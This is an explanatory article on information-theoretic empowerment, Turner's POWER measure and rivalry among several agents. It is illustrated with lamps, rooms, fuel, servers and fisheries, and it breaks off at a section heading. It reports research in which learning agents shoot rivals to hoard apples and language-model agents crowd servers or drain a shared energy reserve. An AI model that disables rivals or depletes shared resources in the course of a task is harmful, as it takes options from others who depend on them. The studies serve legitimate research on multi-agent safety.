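# Rivalrous and shared options when several agents seek empowerment

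## What are empowerment and rivalrous options?

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can shape its own future. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program, and the calculation doesn't depend on what it wants. Computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the idea in 2005 for a single creature in a simple simulated world. Others have since used it to train machines that assist people, and to detect cases where helping one person reduces another's influence.

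When several agents share a world, one agent's gain sometimes reduces what another can do. A driver who takes the last parking space leaves the next driver with one fewer place to park, but a driver who learns a shortcut takes nothing from anyone, at least until the shortcut gets crowded. Economists call a good rivalrous when one person's use of it leaves less for others, and the word also applies to an agent's options. Whether agents that seek power must conflict depends a good deal on which of their options are rivalrous, and arguments about this often confuse different claims that sound alike.

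### Options and bits

An option is a future state that an agent could bring about through its actions. Someone standing in a hall with eight open doors could be in any of eight rooms a minute from now, and being in each room is one option. These are options even if she doesn't want to enter any of the rooms.

Everyday examples suggest that options are worth having in themselves. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that they decide this without imagining how the rest of their lives would go with and without it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in the original *Empowerment* paper, gave similar examples of things that let an agent do more: money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, and the sugar around a bacterium. Strategy in the board game Othello improved sharply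 once players paid attention to mobility, the number of moves available to them.

Counting moves is too crude for a general measure, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and its later sensor readings as the output. The agent has control to the extent that these readings carry information about its actions, so effects it never senses do not count. For example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect of this, the patient has no control over the neuron on their definition.

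The quantity they needed already existed. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write A for the agent's action and S for the state it later observes. Let H(S) stand for the uncertainty about S in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Then

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows the action. If actions make no difference to S, the two terms are equal and the information is zero. If every action has one certain result, the second term vanishes.

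Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, since an agent that always takes the same action conveys no information. Empowerment removes this dependence by using the mix of actions that maximizes mutual information. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations, a maximum known as channel capacity. Over several time steps, the calculation is the same but uses sequences of actions instead of single actions.

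Salge and colleagues show that the formula simplifies in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result. H(S | A) is zero, so empowerment equals the largest H(S) that the agent can produce. This uncertainty is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely, so an agent that can reach n distinguishable states has log2(n) bits of empowerment. One reachable state gives zero bits, two give one bit, and eight give three. Because each doubling adds only one bit, losing one room reduces empowerment far more for an agent that had two than for an agent that had a hundred.

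Empowerment depends on how many different states an agent can reach, not how many action sequences it can choose from. Suppose an agent on an open grid can step north, east, south or west, or stand still. Its 3,125 possible five-move sequences end on only 61 different squares, so its five-step empowerment is log2(61), about 5.9 bits.

Chance lowers an agent's empowerment without removing any of its options. If a lamp has one button for on and one for off, and the buttons always work, the person pressing them has one bit of empowerment. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits, though both states are still possible. If it does the opposite half the time, she has none. Another person pressing the same buttons at whim affects her in the same way as a faulty lamp. The variation in an agent's future caused by what others do is called interference.

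### Effective empowerment and POWER

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiker on a mountain. At the peak she has high empowerment because she can take any of many trails down. She exercises that control when she picks a trail and walks it. Effective empowerment measures this exercise of control. It is the information that an agent's actions carry under the policy it actually follows, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. Empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any policy could achieve from the same starting point.

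In the hall with eight doors, someone who always goes to room 3 has three bits of empowerment but zero effective empowerment. If she tosses a coin to choose between rooms 3 and 4, her effective empowerment is one bit.

Researchers often work with the effective version because they can estimate it. Myers and colleagues used the name in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), where they trained assistants to increase a human's influence over future states. They had samples of how their simulated humans behaved, but not of the best those humans could have done.

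The literature sometimes confuses empowerment, which is a maximum over the ways an agent could act, with effective empowerment, which depends on how it does act. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of which has a key. It assigns higher effective empowerment to the agent with the key, even if that agent never chooses to leave. The paper's formula does not support this, because an unused key adds no information. The key raises the maximum instead. The distinction matters when someone reports that a person's empowerment has fallen, because effective empowerment can fall when the person settles into a habit, even if they still have all the same options.

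Unlike the previous two quantities, POWER takes goals into account. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure the ability to achieve a range of goals. The paper models a single decision-maker with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents a goal. For a given reward function, the optimal value of a state is the most reward an agent starting there could expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate between 0 and 1.

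The POWER of a state is based on its optimal value, averaged over many possible reward functions. The definition subtracts the reward at the starting state, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. It then multiplies the result by (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is the discount rate, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1 and distant rewards count as much as immediate ones.

Turner and colleagues consider a case in which each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent can only stay put, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such draw. A state from which the agent can settle either where it is or in one neighbouring state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. These values depend heavily on the choice of goals. If the agent is rewarded only at the dead end under every goal considered, the dead end has the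 most POWER. Their main results are about what holds for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

A person can have high empowerment and still have little ability to reach her goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure of goal attainment, which adds up how likely a person would be to reach each of a set of candidate goals if she pursued it. They construct cases in which an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment would give her broad influence over things irrelevant to any of those goals, rather than an interface that would let her reach them all. In their simulations of random environments, the two measures rose and fell together but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

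Ji and colleagues have a more favourable result for worlds with finitely many states, where high empowerment guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to an unknown reward if the possible rewards favour no direction over any other. The guarantee fails if the rewards do favour some directions, or if the world is continuous. Empowerment in bits is therefore a reasonable stand-in for usefulness when nothing is known about the goals, but a poor one when they are known to concentrate on a few states.

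Turner and colleagues define POWER for a single agent and treat any other agents as part of the environment. They leave open whether agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

### Rivalry and exclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a good as rivalrous if one person's consumption of it diminishes the ability of others to consume it. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat the same grain, but they can both listen to the same Bruckner symphony. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. This is a separate property from rivalry, so a good can have either, both or neither. Land is excludable because an owner can fence it, but streetlight is not, because Bob cannot stop Sally from walking in the light of a lamp he paid for.

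| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: a grain of rice | Common-pool resource: a fish stock |
| **Non-rivalrous** | Club good: a film in a cinema | Public good: national defence |

Goods can move between these cells. Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until digital technology made it easy to exclude people who had not paid. A car is excludable partly because locks are cheap and the state prosecutes theft. One ship's use of a lighthouse takes nothing from another's until the sea becomes crowded. Rivalry and excludability therefore depend on circumstances, including the law and the number of users, and many economists treat both as matters of degree.

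The same holds for options, but rivalry concerns the use of a thing, and empowerment concerns what an agent could do. Two drivers approaching the last parking space may both have the option of taking it, but at most one can take it. If we calculate each driver's empowerment by assuming the other stays away, the two figures together overstate what the pair could do.

### Fixed totals and equilibrium

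Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, a situation is constant-sum if the agents' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens, and zero-sum if that total is zero. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both. Bob and Sally would each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If one pays for everything, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is that neither pays, because anyone who paid alone would lose, although both would prefer to split the cost. The payoffs add up to 50 if the station is built and to zero if it is not, so the situation is not constant-sum. The broadcast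 is not scarce either, since both could enjoy it at once.

### Eight rooms

Suppose Bob and Sally are in a hall with eight rooms, each with plenty of space for two. Each of them picks a room, walks in and stays. Both can reach eight states, so both have log2(8) = 3 bits of empowerment. Then Bob locks four of the rooms and keeps the key. He still has 3 bits, but Sally can now reach only four rooms, so she falls to log2(4) = 2 bits. With random rewards of the kind Turner and colleagues use, her POWER also falls, from 8/9, the average of the best of eight draws, to 4/5, the average of the best of four.

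Sally has lost one bit of empowerment, measured against a baseline in which the doors stay open. This description depends on the baseline. If all eight rooms had been locked to begin with and Bob had opened four of them, Sally would have ended in the same position, but it would make sense to say that he had empowered her by two bits.

Sally lost the four rooms because she was excluded from them. The rooms are not rivalrous, since Bob could sit in any one of them all day without reducing Sally's use of it. They would be rivalrous if each could hold only one person, and Bob and Sally could then get in each other's way even without locks.

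Bob and Sally's total empowerment can also change. It was 6 bits before Bob turned the key and 5 afterwards. He gained no bits, and if he unlocked the doors, Sally would recover hers without his losing any. The total in bits can vary even when the rooms are strictly divided. Suppose each room is open to only one of them. Their room counts then always add up to eight, but an even split gives 2 + 2 = 4 bits, while a split of seven to one gives about 2.8 + 0 = 2.8 bits. The division is constant-sum in rooms but not in bits, so a claim that total power is fixed means little unless it specifies the unit.

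Whether Bob and Sally are in conflict is a separate question that depends on what they want. If the only room Sally ever wants to enter is one that Bob left open, the locks don't keep her from anything she values, even though they reduce her empowerment by one bit. Conflict can also arise with every door open. Suppose that Bob wants company and Sally wants to be alone, so he scores a point if they end up in the same room and she scores a point if they don't. The payoffs always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum and their interests are completely opposed. In the Nash equilibrium, each picks a room at random, and Bob finds Sally one time in eight. Both still have 3 bits of empowerment, and neither has used up a room.

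One could object that Sally really wanted the option "a room to myself", which Bob's arrival does destroy. This redescription is fair, and it shows that whether options count as rivalrous depends on how finely one describes the states. For goods such as rank, whose value to the holder depends on others having less, the description includes the other person from the start.

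## How is one agent's empowerment measured when others act too?

The outcomes an agent can bring about depend on what other agents do while it acts, so measuring its empowerment requires an assumption about their behavior. Changing that assumption can move the measured value from its maximum to zero.

A staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and another downstairs. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they match. Sally is upstairs and Bob is downstairs. They each set their switch up or down at the same moment, without seeing what the other does, and then both look at the lamp. Sally has two actions and the lamp has two states, so she could have up to one bit of empowerment over it, but the actual amount depends on how Bob acts.

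### What to assume about the other agent

The simplest approach is to predict Bob's behaviour and treat him as part of the environment. If he always leaves his switch in the same position, up or down, Sally has 1 bit, since her two positions give different results. If he usually leaves it down but sets it to up one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits, as with the lamp that was faulty one time in ten. Capdepuy (2010) points out in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* that Sally's empowerment can depend on Bob's habits but not on her own. A version of POWER for several agents needs a similar assumption about the other agents' behaviour, since one agent's best policy depends on the policies of the rest.

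Bob may change his behaviour, perhaps because of what Sally does, which would make the prediction wrong. A more cautious measure is the empowerment she can guarantee if he is hostile. On the staircase, even without knowing her plans, he can take away all her control by tossing a coin to set his switch. The lamp is then on half the time whatever she does, so her empowerment is 0 bits.

The guarantee can also separate situations that look the same under a prediction. In an example from Capdepuy, two agents share a bathroom that holds one, and they never move at the same time. An agent outside the empty bathroom can stay out or go in, and an agent inside can stay in or come out, so empowerment is 1 bit in both situations. But the outside agent's empowerment drops to zero if the other gets in first, while the inside agent keeps its 1 bit whatever the other does.

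The opposite assumption is that others will help. Capdepuy replaces the bathroom with a well, which an agent can enter but cannot leave unless the other agent gets it out. Capdepuy gives the agent in the well 0 bits. If the other agent reliably pulled it out on request, it would have 1 bit, because it could choose between staying and leaving. A figure that assumes help therefore includes options the helper could withdraw.

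Another answer is to assume that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, which requires giving them payoffs. Using empowerment as the payoff doesn't help on the staircase, because neither agent can change its own empowerment, so every pair of policies is an equilibrium. If the payoff is effective empowerment instead, it is an equilibrium for Sally to toss a coin while Bob leaves his switch alone, which gives her 1 bit and him none. But it is also an equilibrium for both to toss coins, because although they both get nothing, neither can do better by changing alone. The equilibrium assumption is more informative in worlds where actions also affect how much control the agents will have later, and Capdepuy computes equilibria for small worlds of that kind.

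Several of these assumptions can be combined. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a measure of human power for an AI system to increase. The measure is related to empowerment but counts the goals a person could reach, giving less weight to those she would reach only by luck. To predict how a person would pursue each goal, the system assumes that she has fixed beliefs about other people, based partly on social norms, and that she expects the worst from the system itself, within the limits of what it has promised. It then scores her chances of reaching each goal using its best estimate of what everyone, including itself, will actually do.

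Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid assuming an equilibrium, because people may have mistaken beliefs about each other and there may be more than one equilibrium. They say the pessimism about the system is meant to give it a reason to make promises, such as labelling its buttons correctly, rather than to be realistic. Every promise rules out some of the bad things a person would otherwise have to allow for.

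There is no single correct assumption, but comparisons have to use the same one throughout. If someone measures Sally's empowerment with a prediction on Monday and with a guarantee on Tuesday, she may appear to have lost one bit even though nothing on the staircase has changed.

### Both agents at once

Measuring each agent's empowerment separately doesn't show what the agents can do at the same time. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) addresses this with the multiple-access channel, a model from communication engineering in which several senders share one receiver, as when mobile phones transmit to the same mast. Here the senders are two agents that act simultaneously, and the receiver is the next state of the world. The model covers a single step from a known starting state, and both agents see the whole result.

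Write A for Sally's action, B for Bob's and R for the result. Let x be the number of bits that Sally's actions carry into the result and y the number that Bob's carry, averaged over many repetitions. If they choose their actions independently, x and y must satisfy three inequalities:

x ≤ I(A; R | B)

y ≤ I(B; R | A)

x + y ≤ I(A, B; R)

The amount of information x that Sally can convey through her action is at most what that action reveals about the result to someone who already knows what Bob did. The same limit applies to Bob's amount, y, with the names exchanged. Together, x and y can't exceed the information that their joint action carries about the result. These limits depend on how Sally and Bob mix their actions. The capacity region is the set of all pairs (x, y) that some mix allows, along with the averages they can reach by alternating between mixes. *On the separation of correlation-assisted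 sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) credits Ahlswede and Liao with the first formula of this kind.

Each pair gives the amounts of control that Sally and Bob exercise at the same time, so these amounts are effective empowerment. If Bob holds still, Sally's amount can rise to the full empowerment she has when he does.

### Two lamps, a dimmer and a staircase

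Three ways of wiring two switches show what the region looks like. All three are noiseless, and each agent has two actions.

In the first house, each switch controls its own lamp, so the result shows both actions. In the second, both switches control one lamp, which is off if neither switch is up, dim if one is, and bright if both are, so the result is the sum of the two actions. The third is the staircase, where the result shows only whether the switches differ, a function called exclusive-or.

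Suppose Bob and Sally each choose an action by tossing a coin. In every house, someone who knew Bob's action could work out Sally's from the result, so the first inequality limits her to 1 bit, and the second limits Bob to 1 bit for the same reason. Only the limit on their total differs between houses. The two lamps have four equally likely results, so the limit is 2 bits. The dimmer is dim half the time and off or bright a quarter of the time each, so the limit is 1.5 bits. The staircase lamp has two equally likely states, so the limit is 1 bit. No other independent mix of actions raises any of these limits.

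| What the result records | Sally's bits if Bob holds still | Sally's bits if Bob tosses a coin | Limit on the total | Shape of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions | 1 | 1 | 2 | Square |
| Their sum | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Square with one corner cut off |
| Their exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 1 | Triangle |

The shape of the region shows how rivalrous the agents' control is. In the square, Sally can have her full bit whatever Bob does. In the triangle, every bit that one of them uses is unavailable to the other. The dimmer is an intermediate case, where Sally can have her full bit while Bob has half a bit, but he can get more only if she accepts less.

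The frontier is the set of empowerment pairs from which neither agent can gain unless the other loses. With two lamps it is a single point, where both have 1 bit, so there is no tradeoff. With the dimmer it is the slanted edge from 1 bit for Sally and 0.5 for Bob to 0.5 for Sally and 1 for Bob. On the staircase it is the whole slanted side of the triangle.

One agent's gain requires another's loss only on the frontier. Suppose Sally and Bob each have a switch that toggles the same staircase lamp, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to flip it. They are far from the frontier. Together they determine the lamp completely, but knowing only one person's action gives no information about the lamp, so neither has any individual control over it. Sally can work out what Bob did after seeing the lamp, but this gives her no influence over the lamp. If Bob leaves his switch alone, Sally gains one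 bit of control and Bob loses none, because he had none. They can also share control by taking turns, with Bob leaving his switch alone on even days and Sally leaving hers alone on odd days. Each then averages 0.5 bits, which puts them on the frontier.

The amount of rivalry also depends on what the agents know. The three inequalities count the information that Sally's action would give to someone who knew Bob's, but as Capdepuy and colleagues point out, she usually doesn't know what Bob did. In the house with the dimmer, if both toss coins and neither knows what the other did, each has only 0.5 bits, which makes 1 bit in total rather than 1.5. The best that Capdepuy found in a numerical search was about 0.52 bits each. So Sally and Bob would interfere with each other less if they could see each other's switches, even with the same wiring.

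### What coordination adds

The limits on the total assume that the agents choose independently. If they coordinate, they may be able to control more together. With the dimmer, their combined control is greatest when all three levels are equally likely, which gives log2(3), or about 1.58 bits. Sally and Bob can't achieve this by choosing independently, but they can if they arrange for their switches to match two times in three.

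Capdepuy and colleagues asked how much agents can gain by coordinating. They searched the roughly 1.5 million channels in which each agent has two actions, the world has four possible results, and all probabilities are multiples of a quarter. Coordination at most doubled the total. One channel that reaches this limit is a lamp that follows the agents' switches if they agree and goes on or off at random if they don't. Independent agents can convey at most 0.5 bits through it, but agents who always agree can convey 1 bit.

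Doubling is not a general limit, although they suggested it might be after finding no exception with other numbers of actions and results. Seshadri and colleagues give a counterexample, a channel built from a guessing game. Each sender submits a question and a guess at the other's question. If both guesses are right, the receiver gets both questions intact, and otherwise it gets a random pair. Senders who coordinate fully can always guess right, so the amount they can convey grows without limit as the list of possible questions gets longer, and so does the gap between them and independent senders. Doubling therefore describes very small worlds, where agents have few ways to miscoordinate.

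Coordination can be measured in bits too, as the information that one agent's action gives about the other's. Capdepuy and colleagues expected the gain from coordination to be no larger than this, and in most of their channels it wasn't. But with the dimmer, about 0.082 bits of coordination brought a gain of about 0.085 bits. They had no explanation, but guessed that the shared information might somehow count twice.

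The less the agents coordinate, the larger the gain is relative to the information their actions share. If the switches match 55% of the time instead of 50%, the total rises by about 0.043 bits, but the actions share only about 0.007 bits. The gain grows in proportion to the shift away from 50%, while the shared information grows with the square of that shift. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2016) proves a result of this type for a class of channels that includes the dimmer. In its model, a helper hears from the senders and passes a little information back to each. As the amount it passes back shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the gain to that amount grows without limit.

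These gains for the pair are not necessarily gains for its members. Suppose Sally and Bob coordinate by listening to the same radio signal. Capdepuy and colleagues show that, after subtracting whatever the signal already determined, the most that the two can add between them is the same as without it. But the signal can change how that total is divided. On the staircase, they can use it to decide whose turn it is, which makes the even split of 0.5 bits each possible.

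They use these results to sort channels into three classes. In a non-interfering channel, such as the two lamps, coordination achieves nothing. In a weakly interfering channel, such as the staircase, it leaves the highest total unchanged but allows new ways of dividing it. In a strongly interfering channel, such as the dimmer, it raises that total.

Their most concrete example has two agents on a row of tiles, and neither can enter a tile the other occupies. They move at the same time. If both head for the same empty tile, one of them gets it at random, and an agent that walks into the other stays where it is. The agents start with zero, one or two empty tiles between them. In one version they can only step left or right, and in the other they can also stay put.

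| Start | Left or right only | With the option to stay: independent | With the option to stay: coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One tile apart | 2 bits | 2.92 bits | 3 bits |
| Two tiles apart | 2 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The agents that can only step left or right never interfere in this technical sense, even when they bump into each other. Each of the four pairs of moves leads to a different arrangement on the tiles, so the total is always log2(4) = 2 bits, and neither agent's share reduces the other's.

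The option to stay put increases the total from every starting position, but it also creates interference when the agents are close. If they start next to each other, there are nine pairs of moves but only six possible arrangements, because several pairs leave both agents where they were. The total is then at most log2(6), about 2.58 bits, and they need to coordinate to reach it. With one tile between them, they interfere only if both step into the gap. If they agree never to do that, eight distinct arrangements remain, which makes 3 bits. With two tiles between them, they cannot meet in one step, so they don't need to coordinate.

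This world is very simple, with two agents, one step and perfect sight. Capdepuy and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results extend to agents that see only part of the world, or to worlds with a memory.

### When one agent turns up the volume

Switches are either up or down, but interference often comes in degrees. Suppose Sally and Bob are in the same room, each talking on the phone to a friend. Each friend hears some background noise and also the other conversation. If the signals and the noise follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and each friend treats the other conversation as more noise, the information that gets through is

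bits = ½ log2(1 + own signal / (noise + interference)).

Here the signals, noise and interference are all measured as power. The interference is the power of the other speaker's signal when it reaches this agent's listener. Let the noise be 1, and let both signals reach both listeners at full strength.

If Bob and Sally each speak with power 3, each has ½ log2(1 + 3/4), or about 0.40 bits, of empowerment. Either would have 1 bit if the other were silent. If Bob raises his power to 15 while Sally stays at 3, he has ½ log2(1 + 15/4), about 1.12 bits, and she has ½ log2(1 + 3/16), about 0.12 bits. Bob's gain causes Sally's loss, but their total rises from about 0.81 to about 1.25 bits, so the channel is rivalrous but not constant-sum.

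If Sally responds by raising her own power to 15, each has about 0.48 bits. Both now use five times their original power and have gained less than 0.08 bits. As long as their power is equal, neither can exceed 0.5 bits however much they use, because each one's signal is no stronger than the interference from the other. Simulations from 2026 in which every agent maximises its own empowerment build on this kind of interference channel.

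Sally and Bob could have had 0.5 bits each from the start, without raising their voices, by speaking in turn, since each would have 1 bit for half the time. The pair of 0.40 and 0.40 was therefore never on the frontier, because both could have gained. They could do better still if each listener could follow both conversations and separate them, instead of hearing the other one as noise. The total limit would then be ½ log2(1 + 6), about 1.40 bits, or 0.70 each, with both speaking at the same time and at the original power.

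## How do scarce resources and chokepoints set agents' options against each other?

Bob's louder phone call drowned out Sally's without using anything up, and she would have recovered her bits as soon as he hung up. Agents can also reduce each other's options by using up something both need, or by holding a place that others have to pass through.

### The last litre

Suppose Sally and Bob take petrol from the same drum. The nearest town is five litres from Sally's house, and each town after that is one litre further along the road. If the drum holds 35 litres, she can end the day at home or in any of 31 towns, which gives her 32 options, or 5 bits of empowerment. If Bob burns a litre, she can no longer reach the farthest town, which needed all 35, so she loses about 0.05 bits.

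| Litres left | Sally's options | Her empowerment | Her loss if Bob burns one more litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 32 | 5 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 19 | 16 | 4 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 11 | 8 | 3 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 7 | 4 | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 5 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When only five litres are left in the drum, Bob harms Sally as much by burning one litre as he would by burning 16 from a full drum. Once the drum falls below five litres, she can't travel anywhere, so he can burn the rest without harming her further.

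The drop is sharper if Sally has one particular goal. If she only ever needs to reach a hospital, and the trip takes ten litres, Bob's driving doesn't affect her while at least ten litres remain, but if he then uses another litre she can't get there. Petrol is rivalrous in the economist's sense however full the drum is, but the rivalry only harms her once there is less left than she needs.

Leibo, Zambaldi and their co-authors at DeepMind looked for this effect in agents that learn by trial and error. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), they put two agents on a grid to collect apples worth one point each. A picked apple grew back after a fixed delay. Each agent also had a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earned no points, so an agent's only reason to do it was to have the apples to itself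 for a while.

The researchers trained the agents for 40 million steps, varying how long apples took to return and how long a hit removed the rival. The agents fired more often when either time was longer. When apples returned faster than one agent could pick them, even agents that put a lot of weight on future rewards did not learn to attack, since removing the rival would not have let them collect more apples.

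Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in this game. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves got more reward by hunting together, coordination was harder to learn, and larger networks made the agents more cooperative. Greater ability therefore helped the agents learn whichever complicated behaviour brought more reward, whether aggression or cooperation.

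### Capacity and crowding

Many resources do not run down with use. Drivers can share a road without slowing each other until it fills up, after which each extra car slows the rest. Economists call this congestion.

Suppose a server can process six jobs an hour, and picks six at random if it receives more. Sally can submit a job or not, and then sees only whether it went through. If up to five other people always submit jobs, any job she submits goes through, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. With six others, her job goes through six times in seven, and her empowerment falls to about 0.70 bits. With eight others, it falls to about 0.47 bits.

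In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied how language-model agents share capacity of this kind. In one test, nine agents each had one unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could take six jobs and server B could take two. An out-of-date status report listed A as down, although another agent's job had just gone through there. In half the runs, the researchers told the nine agents about this success.

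Among agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 that also knew a recovered server would stay up, the news cut missed deadlines from 30% to 19% of all jobs. But in all 24 of those runs, all nine agents, which had received the same prompt, then chose A. Six of the nine jobs finished in each run, and B stood idle. Any one agent would have been certain to finish by switching to B, compared with a six-in-nine chance at A.

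Scarcity made one failure unavoidable, since there were nine jobs and eight places. Crowding caused two more, which the agents could have avoided without making any of them worse off. All five models in the study left some capacity unused, including the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The researchers also gave the agents numbers without explaining their purpose. Groups whose members had different numbers completed more jobs than groups whose members shared one number, but only with GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a way to behave differently. The radio signal also coordinated Sally and Bob, letting them take turns on the staircase, but it could be the same for both because their positions already differed.

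More ability does not reliably prevent overload either. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents, running language models that were tiny by current standards, decide in each round whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Agents scored a point for using the resource when demand stayed within capacity, or for holding back when demand exceeded it. Johnson compared increasingly sophisticated populations, adding a variety of models, learning from results, and the ability to form groups. These additions reduced overload when the resource could serve more than about half the agents, and generally increased it when capacity was lower.

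The comparison under scarcity is weaker evidence against the sophisticated agents than it looks, because the simplest agents had an advantage. Johnson set their chance of using the resource to its capacity divided by the number of agents, and the other agents knew neither number. Johnson also reports that some agents did very well out of the collective failure. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, while its most successful type of agent won 84.2% of the time. But under the scoring rule, an agent can win an overloaded round only by holding back, so at least about 90% of those wins came from staying away from the resource rather than capturing it.

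### Common pools

Some common-pool resources, such as fish stocks, grow back, so the threshold that matters is the rate of regrowth. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives an example in which five agents fish in one lake. After each round's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round, so the group needs 35.

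Suppose five agents share a lake, each needs 7 units of fish per round, and the remaining stock doubles between rounds up to the lake's capacity. If the lake can hold 100 units, the agents can take 50 every round forever, which is 15 more than they need. If it can hold only 56, they can take no more than 28 per round without depleting it. If they take 35 anyway, a full lake falls to 21 and recovers to 42, then falls to 7 and recovers to 14. That is enough for only two agents in the third round, although the lake could have fed four indefinitely.

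Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) explain in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* why agents overuse a shared stock even when they can foresee its depletion. Each agent keeps everything it catches, but the whole group shares the damage to the stock. An agent that holds back alone is certain to lose some of its catch and can't save the stock if the others carry on.

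The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that it isn't inevitable. Communities have sustained shared resources for a long time by monitoring use, punishing violations in graduated steps, and governing at several levels, as Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) recount in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Enforcement matters because agents that respect a limit lose out to agents that don't, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes about software agents from different organisations.

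Perolat and colleagues tested what happens without any of these institutions. Twelve agents learned to collect apples, which grew back faster when other apples were nearby and never grew back in a patch that the agents had stripped bare. At first the agents wandered at random and collected plenty. After about 900 rounds they had become efficient pickers and began to strip the map partway through each round. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

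The harvest then recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had learned to tag each other with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps, rather than to restrain their own picking. The tagging left fewer agents picking at any one time. When the researchers took the beam away, the agents were much more likely to exhaust the apples.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a comparable test on language models in 2026. Four copies of the same model played households that shared an energy reserve, each instructed to keep its own power on. Without savings, they needed a total of 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve per round. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full, and the researchers varied this peak refill rate while keeping demand the same. They warned the agents in the prompt that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but didn't ask them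 to protect it.

| Peak refill per round | Demand relative to peak refill | Average shortfall of the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.8 | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 1.0 | 0% to 0.5% |
| 10.00 kWh | 1.1 | 13% to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 1.2 | 39% to 58% |

The shortfall is how far the reserve lay below its most productive level, averaged over 24 rounds. The ranges cover GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In the last row, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, although demand was only a fifth above what the reserve could replace.

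The language models could have avoided running down the reserve by switching off some appliances or storing more of their daytime surplus. In the researchers' calculations, a planner acting for all four households kept the reserve healthy in every condition, and so did purely selfish households that gave enough weight to later rounds. Selfish households that discounted the future by 10% per round, instead of 5%, ran the reserve down about as far as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. The experiment doesn't show whether the models planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate. Asking them to reason harder reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not help the other two models.

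The threshold matters in these experiments as it did in 2017, but the failures look different. The earlier agents began with no knowledge, learned over many games and had a weapon. The newer ones could read a description of their situation from the start, but could not attack or exclude anyone. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes overreach, where many agents ask for too much at once, from monopolization, where a few agents take most of the supply. The experiments on servers and energy found overreach, but they provide little evidence on whether language models would hoard a resource if they could exclude others.

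### One bridge

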